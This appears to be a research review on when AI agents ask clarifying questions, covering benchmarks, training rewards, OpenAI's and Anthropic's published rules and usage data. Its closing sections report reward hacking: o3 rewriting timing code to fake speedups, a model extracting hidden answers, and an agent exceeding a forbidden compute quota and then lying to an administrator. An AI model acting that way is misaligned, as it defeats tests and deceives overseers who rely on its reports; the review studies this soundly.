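One office task is to format a spreadsheet with sky-blue header cells and centred text. A language model lists the details that could be removed from the request and scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (how badly the task would go with the wrong value) and for guessability (how easily an agent could recover the right one). The priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). An exact colour code matters and is impossible to guess, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The name of an input file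 matters just as much, but an agent might find it in the folder, so its priority is 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The model then rewrites the request without one or two details, so the agent might not know which colour to use for the header cells.

Agents then attempted each altered task several times. Pu and colleagues called a task "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if some attempts succeeded and the results varied, and "benign" if every attempt succeeded. They discarded tasks that had become different but complete requests, such as "Find me all users" where the original asked for users aged 18 to 34. The final set has 121 outcome-critical tasks, 94 divergent ones and 70 benign ones.

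Each agent had a tool called ask_user, which sent a question to another language model playing the user. The simulated user saw the original request and answered only questions about the missing details.

### How often the models asked

The table gives the results for MCP-Atlas. Success means that at least one of three attempts met the test's standard.

| Model | Success with complete request | Success with details missing | Success when it could ask | Attempts in which it asked | Points gained per question |
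|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |

The last column divides the improvement in success by the total number of questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 attempts and improved by 32 points, or 0.17 per question. (It averaged 1.11 questions in the attempts where it asked any, so 186 questions would mean it asked in about 56 per cent of attempts, not 73. The rates are therefore approximate.)

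Asking for clarification helped all five models. On the outcome-critical tasks in MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 succeeded 14 per cent of the time without the tool for asking questions and 70 per cent with it. GPT-5.2 asked in almost every attempt but gained no more than Sonnet, which asked far fewer questions. A language model acting as judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38 per cent of the attempts in which it asked anything, compared with 8 to 22 per cent for the other models. The judge also found that models often bundled several questions into one.

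Some agents asked a question and then ignored or misapplied the reply. Among failed attempts in which the agent had asked a question, the judge found this error in 41 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts and 12 per cent of Opus 4.5's.

The models asked for clarification less often on coding tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11 per cent of attempts and its score didn't improve, but it already had the best score with details missing, 79 per cent. An agent can sometimes work out a missing detail by reading the rest of the program, so not asking isn't necessarily a failure. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of attempts on the same test and improved from 69 to 91 per cent.

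### When asking is costly

Pu and colleagues also gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and measured partial credit, the share of a task's checkpoints that the agent passed.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Points of partial credit gained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
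| Very busy with high-stakes work | 124 | 16.7 |

Sonnet asked the busy user fewer than half as many questions as the waiting user, but kept about two thirds of the benefit. Its 124 questions to the busy user added 0.13 points each, while the 142 extra questions to the waiting user added only 0.06 points each. It also asked more when the missing detail mattered more, averaging 0.99 questions per attempt on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user and 0.22 on benign tasks with the busy user.

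Sonnet may have been weighing the value of an answer against the user's time, or it may simply have been following orders in the descriptions. The researchers told it "Do not guess" when the user was waiting, and told it to interrupt the busy user only to prevent a factual failure. A cleaner test would state how busy the user was and leave the decision to the agent.

### Hints and helpful users

Every agent in LHAW was also told that the task "may be missing critical information" and that it should use ask_user to get any missing details. The results therefore show how agents behave after this warning, and agents without it might ask much less.

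The instructions also said that an automatic grader would check the output for exact answers. Like the purchasing agent with an unknown checker, an agent told this has a reason to ask the user, because the user's answer is a clue to what the grader will accept. In LHAW the grader checks for what the original request specified, so asking helps the user whether the agent is trying to satisfy the user or the grader. But the rate of asking doesn't show which.

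The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since it always knew what it had left out, answered at once and never got annoyed. Real people often discover what they left out only when they see the wrong result. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three junior researchers put questions from their own work to an AI research agent for two weeks, rewriting each question until they were satisfied with the answer. Of the 203 questions they rewrote, 176 ended up with information that the first version lacked, usually the scope of the question, a precise technical term or a preference about the answer. An agent that asked the researchers for these details at the start might not have got a useful reply.

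### Ask, assume or unaware

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three research tests. They gave the questions to three agents that search the literature and write reports, without hinting that anything was missing. One question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the question no longer mentioned the operation, an agent called DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Two of the agents cite their sources, and their citations supported their claims about as often as before, so a reader would have little warning that a report had answered a different question.

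The researchers sorted the responses into three groups. In an "asks" response, the agent asks the user a question instead of answering. In an "assumes" response, it recognises the gap, states a guess and carries on. In an "unaware" response, it answers without any sign of recognising the gap. The table covers questions from two of the tests, with all removable information taken out.

| Agent | Test | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
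|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |

On ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 recognised the gap only about a quarter of the time but asked in 70 per cent of those cases, so it mainly needed to get better at noticing. On DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu recognised the gap in about half its answers but almost never asked. Better noticing wouldn't change that, because DR Tulu guessed even when it had recognised the gap. This fits the reply to the critics that a system can recognise an ambiguity and still have no reason to ask about it.

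A more ordinary explanation for DR Tulu's behaviour is that an agent that asked a question gave up its chance to write a report, and the experiment had no simulated user to answer it. Stating an assumption was arguably more helpful, since a reader could see and correct it. Even so, in three of the four types of altered question, reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice only the more serious gaps, so the questions that led them to state assumptions would have been harder to begin with.

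Another language model sorted the responses, and its labels closely matched the researchers' judgements on a sample of 192. It could judge only what an agent wrote down, so some of the "unaware" agents may have noticed the gap without mentioning it.

### From doubt to a question

*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple game to test whether models ask questions when they are uncertain. A person describes one of three grids of coloured squares, for example "Bottom left is bright pink", and a model has to pick the right grid. The researchers first ran each round five times without allowing questions, and measured the model's confidence by how much its five answers agreed. They then told the model to ask a question if it was uncertain.

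GPT-5-mini picked the right grid in 91 per cent of rounds when it couldn't ask questions. When allowed to ask, it did so in 13 per cent of rounds, and it had been right without asking in only 71 per cent of those. It therefore tended to ask in rounds where it was more likely to be wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger open model from Alibaba, was right in 77 per cent of rounds without asking. It asked in 24 per cent of rounds, but it had been right without asking in 78 per cent of those. On a larger set of rounds, it was slightly more likely to ask in those it had got wrong. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right only about half the time and almost never asked. Its five answers usually agreed, so by this measure it was rarely uncertain.

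One of the researchers answered the 72B model's 116 questions and judged only 42 per cent of them relevant. A typical irrelevant question was "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?", which doesn't identify what the model is unsure about. After receiving her answers, the model got four fewer of those rounds right than it had before.

An agent with low confidence doesn't always need to ask a question. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that a shopping agent may be unsure because many products look alike or because "find me a shirt" leaves out the size. Asking the user makes sense if the size is missing, but an agent facing many similar shirts may only need to choose carefully. Matsnev had agents report their confidence in the next action separately from their doubt about the request, and ask the user if that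 doubt passed a set level. Half the tasks were missing information. A combined measure tracked how many incomplete requests the agents caught and how rarely they queried complete ones. In a simulated household, this method improved that measure by an average of 73 per cent across five models, compared with asking for a single confidence score. The single score apparently left out some of the information the models had about the requests.

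### Why training favours an answer

Companies usually train chat models partly on ratings of their replies. Suppose a user asks for a company's tax loss without giving the year, and the accounts list two years. The rater has one year in mind and, on an invented scale of 0 to 10, gives the right figure 9, the wrong figure 3, and "Which year do you mean?" 5, because the question is sensible but leaves the work undone. A model that guesses is right half the time and averages 6, so training on these ratings teaches it to guess rather than ask.

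The result changes if the rater waits until the conversation is over to score it. The model that asked for clarification would by then have given the right figure and earned 9, or 8 after losing a point for the extra message. The problem is worse if the rater doesn't know which year the user meant, because either figure might look like a full answer.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly argue, in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, that developers train language models mainly to answer, and that human and AI judges tend to reward how well a reply reads more than how much information it would obtain. They drew this from earlier research and didn't themselves measure how raters treat questions.

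Researchers compared two ways of training a small model to ask questions on behalf of a customer-service agent. When the reward was an AI judge's rating of the questions, the small model asked 2.9 questions per task, and the agent completed 13.2 per cent of tasks. When the reward was how much the user's reply raised the model's probability for the user's true goal, it asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent completed 17.8 per cent. Without the small model, the agent completed 15.4 per cent. The difference between the two rewards is in the direction the argument predicts, but the evidence is thin because they did equally well on retail tasks and the whole difference comes from 50 airline tasks.

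### Rewarding questions

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tried to change what training rewards. They used their method, CIGAsk, to train two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The main test, PACIFIC, has questions about company accounts, and its makers labelled about 16 per cent of them ambiguous. Accuracy is the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

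Simpler methods didn't work. When the 7B model could choose between asking and answering, it asked for clarification on 33 per cent of the ambiguous questions and 41 per cent of the clear ones. When it had to ask every time, its accuracy was 0.18, compared with 0.31 when it answered at once. Training both models to imitate example conversations that contained clarifying questions improved their answers, but the models never asked any questions themselves.

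CIGAsk then uses reinforcement learning. The model tries each problem five times, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned the most reward. The reward has three parts:

- The model earns up to 1 point for the accuracy of its final answer.
- For each question it asks, it earns 0.3 × (log P₁ − log P₀). P₁ is the probability that a frozen copy of the model gives to the correct answer after seeing the user's reply, and P₀ is the probability it gives with the reply removed.
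- On an ambiguous problem, it earns a bonus of 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. On a clear problem, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets no bonus for answering directly.

One PACIFIC question asks for an operating loss carryforward, a past loss that a company can set against future tax, without giving the year. An untrained model asked for "more context", and the simulated user just repeated the question. The trained model asked which period the user meant and got "as of December 31, 2019". Suppose the frozen copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.4 without a useful reply and 0.9 with one. The vague question earns nothing from the second part of the reward, and the precise one earns 0.3 × log(0.9/0.4), or about 0.24. If the model then answers correctly, it collects 1 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 1.54. If it guesses between two years instead, it averages 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. (Li and colleagues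 rescale the parts before training, so these sums only illustrate the incentives.)

They also trained the 7B model with parts of the reward missing.

| Reward | Asks if ambiguous | Asks if clear | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.68 |
| Final answer and useful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.74 |
| Final answer and bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.74 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.80 |

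Rewarding only the final answer produced few questions, even though a model that asked would get more answers right, probably because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. If the model asks a question once in a hundred attempts, about 95 per cent of its groups of five attempts contain no question, and training on those groups cannot strengthen asking. The few questions it does ask may also be poor. One common failure was to write a question and then make up the user's reply.

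Most of the increase in asking came from the bonus, which depends on a label that people attached to each problem in advance, so the developers in effect supplied the missing premise. The model asks because asking about the labelled problems earns points, and the reward for useful replies makes its questions better. It still asks too much. Out of 100 PACIFIC questions, it would request clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and about 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its requests would go to users who had already been clear. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, using a simulated user that always knew the answer.

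### Do stronger models ask more, or ask better?

If asking for clarification came with intelligence, stronger models should ask more often when information is missing, or at least ask better questions. Comparing rates across studies can't test this, because some agents had been told to ask and others hadn't. Comparisons within a study are fairer. LHAW includes a more capable model and a cheaper one from each of Anthropic and Google.

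| Comparison | Asks: stronger model | Asks: cheaper model | Gain per question: stronger | Gain per question: cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, MCP-Atlas | 73% | 73% | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, TheAgentCompany | 48% | 79% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, MCP-Atlas | 63% | 50% | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, TheAgentCompany | 18% | 32% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
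| Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, SWE-Bench Pro | 12% | 0% | 0.06 | No questions |

The stronger model asked more in two comparisons, less in two and equally often in one. It gained more per question in three of the four comparisons where both models asked. This is weak evidence that stronger models ask better questions, but the gains on TheAgentCompany come from only four to six tasks per model. Models from different companies differed much more in how often they asked. GPT-5.2 asked in over 80 per cent of attempts on all three tests, while Opus 4.5, which did about as well with complete instructions, asked much less. Training is the most obvious explanation.

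Results in the grid game were similar. The weakest model rarely asked for clarification, the middle one asked most but often pointlessly, and the strongest asked less but at better moments. The research agents are harder to rank because GPT-5.4 asked far more often than DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, but both did better than it on complete ResearchQA questions.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested the quality of questions directly. They had GPT-5 rewrite bug reports, leaving out information such as the error message. One model then wrote questions, GPT-5 answered them from the original report, and a separate coding agent tried to fix the bug. They used the same coding agent every time, so any difference in results came from the questions.

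| Who wrote the questions | Questions per report | Faults fixed, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 56 |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 89 |
| CLARITI, a trained model with 8 billion parameters | 3.0 | 92 |

With the original reports, the agent fixed 104 faults. The researchers had instructed the models to write questions, so the numbers of questions are weak evidence of whether a model would choose to ask. But GPT-5 benefited much more from its questions than the smaller GPT-5 nano, which asked about the same number. The researchers trained CLARITI to ask for things that users can provide and that help with the repair. For instance, a user can copy the stack trace, a record of where the program crashed, but few users could say in what order the program's internal components run. CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three faults, but it needed 41 per cent fewer questions. Asking well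 therefore seems to depend on specific training as well as general ability.

Most of the tasks in these studies are short, and a wrong guess leads only to a failed test. CLARITI asks all its questions before work begins, the research agents could use their tools at most 15 times, and the grid game ends after one choice. An agent working for days might have more reason to ask, because an early mistake could spoil all the later work, but it would also have more chances to find the missing detail itself.

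CIGAsk provides the clearest example of a stronger model asking clarifying questions both more often and better. After the same training, the 3B model asked for clarification on about 54 per cent of ambiguous questions and 18 per cent of clear ones, while the 7B model did so on about 87 and 26 per cent. The 7B model was also more accurate on the problems where it asked, scoring 0.77 against the 3B model's 0.63.

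## Deployed assistants: the rules they are given and how often they ask

The models in the CIGAsk experiment asked about missing details because researchers rewarded them for it. Companies that sell AI assistants also have to decide whether their models should ask, and two of them publish what they decided. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026.

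### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI organises the revised Spec around five values and treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model should work out what OpenAI, developers and users want rather than obey literally, and use its judgement when that understanding is incomplete. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage describing two errors. A model that follows only the words fails in cases nobody anticipated, and a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

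A clarifying question avoids both errors, but OpenAI doesn't want the model to ask one every time. On Mowshowitz's reading, the model should cover every interpretation of an ambiguous request if it can, as Gemini did when it listed the Santas from four versions of a film. It should check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection, and otherwise ask for clarification as needed or offer something safer.

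Sometimes the model should state an assumption and proceed. If a user wants help comparing job offers and has said before that they like predictable hours, the model can use that preference, provided the user can see the assumption and correct it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes someone who wants a marketing plan for a restaurant group and named its three restaurants in earlier conversations. ChatGPT shouldn't annoy them by asking which company they mean.

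In another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to find chicken pad thai nearby and order it if it's under $20. An old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the assistant to find a restaurant, mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note. It considers it bad to order without mentioning the allergy or to add the note without asking.

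The value of information explains why a question makes sense here. If an allergic reaction is a thousand times worse than an interruption, the assistant should ask whenever the answer has more than one chance in a thousand of preventing the reaction. Mowshowitz finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts and few people with that allergy would order it. He also complains more broadly that many of the new examples have answers that are right for several reasons, so a model can't learn from them what to do in hard cases. The hard cases are those near the threshold, where the interruption and the risk are about equally bad.

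People can also give the assistant standing instructions. Suppose a user has asked it to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The assistant should ask whether they want to make an exception, and order the cake if they say yes. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it should order them without asking, because the earlier instruction was about the user's own impulses. Under OpenAI's rule, a person's latest instruction overrides their earlier ones, so the assistant defers to what the user wants now. Mowshowitz would like people to be able to bind themselves more firmly than this.

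### Before an action that is hard to undo

OpenAI is stricter when ChatGPT spends money or changes settings on someone's behalf. Clubic gives these examples from the revised Spec:

- Before booking a business trip to London, the model proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. It must not exceed them, even if doing so would serve the user's interests.
- A user lets it pay a supplier's regular invoices below $5,000 without asking. It must still stop if the supplier's bank details change from one month to the next.
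- It is applying new security rules from a company's internal wiki, and finds an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. It must ask for confirmation before changing any settings.

The supplier example matters most for the claim that an AI would ask. The instruction is clear, and the assistant has permission to pay without asking. But the user gave that permission assuming the money would go to the usual account, and the assistant has to notice that this may not be true. A rule such as "ask if the instruction is ambiguous" wouldn't cover this case.

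OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can change them. Nobody outside the company can override a root-level rule, but users can explicitly override a user-level one, and a guideline is a weak default that context alone can override. In the October revision, OpenAI moved its rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reported Claude Opus's opinion that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already authorise. OpenAI kept one related rule at the root level. Unless explicitly told otherwise, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

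### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Askell and Carlsmith take the second approach in *Claude's constitution*. They want Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider the goals behind them, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They treat asking as part of being helpful and let Claude judge when a question is worth the interruption.

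Askell and Carlsmith recognise that stopping to wait for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks. They want Claude to look for ways around this, such as sending a question and carrying on with other work, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. They also want it to take special care before a destructive action, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

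This is close to the calculation for the purchasing agent that earned points for the right paper, but it is expressed in words instead of numbers. The constitution doesn't set a confidence level below which Claude must ask. Leaving it out suits situations nobody foresaw, but makes it harder for a user to predict when Claude will stop to ask.

### Cleaning up a folder

An earlier, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gave the example of an assistant that misunderstands the request "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To prevent such mistakes, OpenAI instructed the assistant to identify which of its actions depended on assumptions about what the user wanted, and to ask questions where appropriate.

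Suppose someone tells an assistant to "clean up the old files in this folder", and most of the files haven't been opened for two years. The assistant estimates a 0.8 chance that the person wants the files deleted and a 0.2 chance that they want them kept somewhere out of the way. In this invented example, deleting unwanted files is worth 10, deleting files the person wanted is worth −100, and moving them all to an archive folder is worth 8 in either case. Asking a question first reduces the value of the outcome by 2.

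| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deletes the files | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 |
| Asks, then deletes or archives them | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 − 2 = 7.6 |
| Archives them and tells the person | 8 |

The assistant does best by archiving the files without asking, and both companies' texts allow this. Archiving counts as an assumption the user can see and correct under OpenAI's text, and as a choice the user can reverse under Anthropic's. An assistant can therefore take a reversible action instead of asking, even when it is unsure what the person meant.

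If the disk is full and the assistant has nowhere to move the files, it can delete them, ask or do nothing. Deleting is still worth −12, asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, and doing nothing is worth 0. In this case it should ask, and both companies would want it to.

The texts may differ if the person says, "Delete everything older than two years, and don't ask me." Under OpenAI's ranking, a user can explicitly override a user-level rule about side effects, so the assistant should normally delete the files. But if it discovers that the folder also holds the accounts department's only copy of its tax records, the supplier example suggests that it should stop, because the user probably didn't know this when giving permission. Claude would have to weigh the clear instruction against the special care that Anthropic wants before destructive actions. It would probably also stop at the tax records,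 but it would decide by judgement rather than by comparison with a listed case.

### When nobody is there to answer

drun's *Model Spec*, a copy of OpenAI's first draft from May 2024, includes a setting called "interactive". When it was on, as it was by default, the assistant wrote in a chatty style and asked clarifying questions. When a developer turned it off, the assistant was supposed to output only the requested content. This suits a program that translates product descriptions overnight, because a question in the output would end up on a web page.

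A switch is less suitable for an agent that can delete files. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* described a different approach for agents with underspecified tasks, in which the model fills in missing details itself while keeping side effects under control. For the London trip, the assistant also prepares for the user's absence by getting the budget and deadline approved at the start, so it can work alone within them.

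If the assistant cleans the folder at night, it can archive the files, leave a list of them, and ask whether to delete them. If the disk is full, it should leave the files alone and do other work until someone replies. It is dangerous for the assistant's instructions or rewards to make an unfinished task look like failure, because the assistant then has a reason to treat its best guess as permission.

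### How often Claude Code asks

Companies hold most of the records researchers need to find out whether assistants ask real users questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, its coding agent, and with its public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. Anthropic analysed them with a tool designed to protect users' privacy.

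Darwin's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* reports that, on complex tasks, Claude asked for it more than twice as often as people interrupted Claude. Both could be true, since they are different comparisons.

Darwin also lists the most common reasons for stopping on each side.

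| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% | Claude seemed slow or stuck | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |

Only about one stop in eight was to clarify a vague request, the case that critics of AI risk arguments have in mind. Diagnostic information, such as the text of an error message, is usually a fact about the program that an agent with almost any objective would need. Choices between approaches are harder to classify, because a question like "Shall I use a database or a text file?" may be about what the user wants or only about the best way to provide it.

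Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied technical context that Claude lacked. In some of those cases Claude should presumably have asked first. Counting Claude's questions doesn't measure how often it guessed wrongly without anyone noticing.

Assistants ask more often as tasks get harder, which the value of information predicts because a wrong guess on a hard task wastes more work. The same rise would be expected if harder tasks simply contain more gaps. Separating these explanations would require keeping the task the same and changing the stakes, as LHAW partly did by describing the user as busy.

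### How often people interrupt

Experienced users interrupted Claude at a rate of about 9 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also approved fewer actions before Claude took them. learn-anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that users at first let Claude act without waiting for permission (full auto-approval) in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rises with experience.

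Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something matters. It considers this a sensible form of oversight. But this oversight depends on the user watching, and the longest stretches of work have grown. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of the time Claude worked without stopping, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

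Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the most challenging internal tasks doubled. This doesn't contradict the rise from 5 to 9 per cent, which is a difference between new and experienced customers, not a change among the company's own staff over time.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which chose what to measure, sells the product and trains Claude to ask, so it has an interest in showing that Claude asks well. It has since analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but mainly to learn whether people without coding experience can direct an agent.

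OpenAI's nearest equivalent, described in Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), is a set of tests of how well models follow the Model Spec. The Spec covers many other subjects, including honesty and sensitive topics, so a model could score well and still handle clarifying questions badly. Independent researchers rarely have access to private sessions, and most rely on simulated users, as Pu and colleagues did.

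### Too many questions

An assistant that asks more questions can make its user less safe, even if each question seems prudent to its designers, because the user has limited time to read them. Suppose a user has time to read ten requests a day properly and approves the rest without reading. If the assistant sends ten, two of which would cause serious damage if approved, the user catches both. If it sends fifty, still with two harmful ones, and the user reads ten at random, they catch 0.4 on average.

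A rule that an AI must always check first protects people less than it seems to, because approval is useful only if the person's answer depends on the plan. An assistant whose user says yes to everything gains nothing by waiting for approval, like the off-switch robot that waits for a random event unrelated to the plan's value.

Users still write such rules for themselves. OpenAI now offers assistants called dots, which work between conversations and can use connected apps. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends telling a dot never to make a purchase without explicit approval, and never to send an email until the user has approved the exact wording and recipients. It adds that a budget is a limit and not permission to spend, and that approving one message doesn't approve later ones. These rules address mistakes an assistant might make, but the email rule would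 require someone who sends forty emails a day to approve each one.

OpenAI's supplier example is a better compromise. The user approves ordinary invoices once, and the assistant asks again only when the bank details change. The user then sees few questions and has reason to look closely at each one. However, the assistant has to recognise the unusual invoice, whereas a rule that covers every payment requires no judgement.

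### Who decides that the assistant asks

In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic calls the constitution a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but admits that the model's outputs may not always match it. OpenAI also says that its current models don't yet fully reflect its revised Spec, and that it is exploring new training methods to help them absorb it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

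LeCun's remark about cars without brakes looks more plausible now than it did in 2019, because two of the leading developers have since written that their models should look past the literal instruction, check doubtful assumptions and take care with actions that are hard to reverse. They had commercial as well as safety reasons, since customers don't want an assistant that deletes important records.

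The same documents support the reply to the critics. OpenAI could turn clarifying questions off with a setting in 2024, and in 2026 it changed who may override the rule on side effects. Another company could make different decisions about its own product. A critic might answer that training only refines a habit that capable models would have had anyway. Released products can't settle this, because their developers have already trained them. The nearest evidence is the CIGAsk study, in which imitating example conversations wasn't enough to make the models ask.

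## Models that knew what was meant and went ahead

Some of the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested noticed that a question was incomplete and guessed, which is forgivable when nobody is there to answer. In other recorded cases, the request was missing nothing important, and the model could state what its user or tester wanted but did something else without asking. Asking for clarification would have given it no new information, so the only useful thing it could have asked for was permission.

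### A faster clock

The best-known cases come from METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. In June 2025 it published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test measure in ways its designers did not intend. METR had given OpenAI's o3 model a large set of software tasks called HCAST and a smaller set of AI research problems called RE-Bench.

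One RE-Bench task asks the agent to make an operation on a graphics chip run faster. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that when METR tested an early version of o3 on this task, the model successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. For example, it replaced the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny runtime regardless of how fast the program ran.

In another task, the AI has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the resulting model almost the same. o3 cheated in every attempt that METR recorded. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, chose to re-run this task because it was so easy to cheat on.

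These rates aren't typical of the model. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs, about 30 per cent, but in only 8 of 1,087 HCAST runs, or 0.7 per cent. One likely reason is that agents on RE-Bench can read the code that scores them. Rates also vary between RE-Bench tasks, so the 30 per cent average depends heavily on which tasks METR included.

METR then asked o3 ten times whether its behaviour had matched the user's intentions, and o3 said no every time. METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted, since they disavowed the cheating when asked.

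However, o3 gave these answers afterwards, which makes them weaker evidence. A model may recognise a trick as cheating when it looks back over its work, without having considered whether it was cheating at the time. The ten answers show that o3 could tell what the user meant, but not that it used this knowledge when it changed the clock.

In variants of METR's task that other researchers wrote, o3 often cheated even when they had told it not to. OpenAI's system card also describes tests by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI systems. In one, an agent had 100 credits of computing time, too few for an urgent job, and an instruction not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500 and ran the job. When a system administrator asked about the unusual figure, it said it had stayed within the original limit, and it made up another explanation for its success.

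The agent must have known the limit was binding, or it would have had no reason to lie about it. In another of Apollo's tests, o3 promised not to use a certain tool in exchange for administrator rights, then used the tool when it helped with the task. Apollo had given the models a goal and strongly nudged them to pursue it, and the system card gives no rate for either behaviour. These cases therefore show that the models can act this way under pressure, but not how often users would encounter it.

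### A measurement that cheating spoiled

A year later, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run with the same software. METR defined cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting a fault in the test or using a strategy the task disallowed. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

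METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| How METR counts the attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
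| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The middle one is so uncertain because excluding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have cheated, by METR's definition, in every attempt at those tasks. As with o3, the cheating was concentrated in particular tasks.

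METR cautioned that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can also change how often a model cheats, which could explain some of the difference between models. OpenAI doesn't dispute the finding in general, since it acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its own system card, as Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff the right to review METR's post, but METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

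### Past the limits of the task

Going beyond what a user has authorised is closer to the cases that worry people who warn about AI risk than gaming a test is. A test score is an odd goal for a model, and a critic could call gaming one a harmless quirk.

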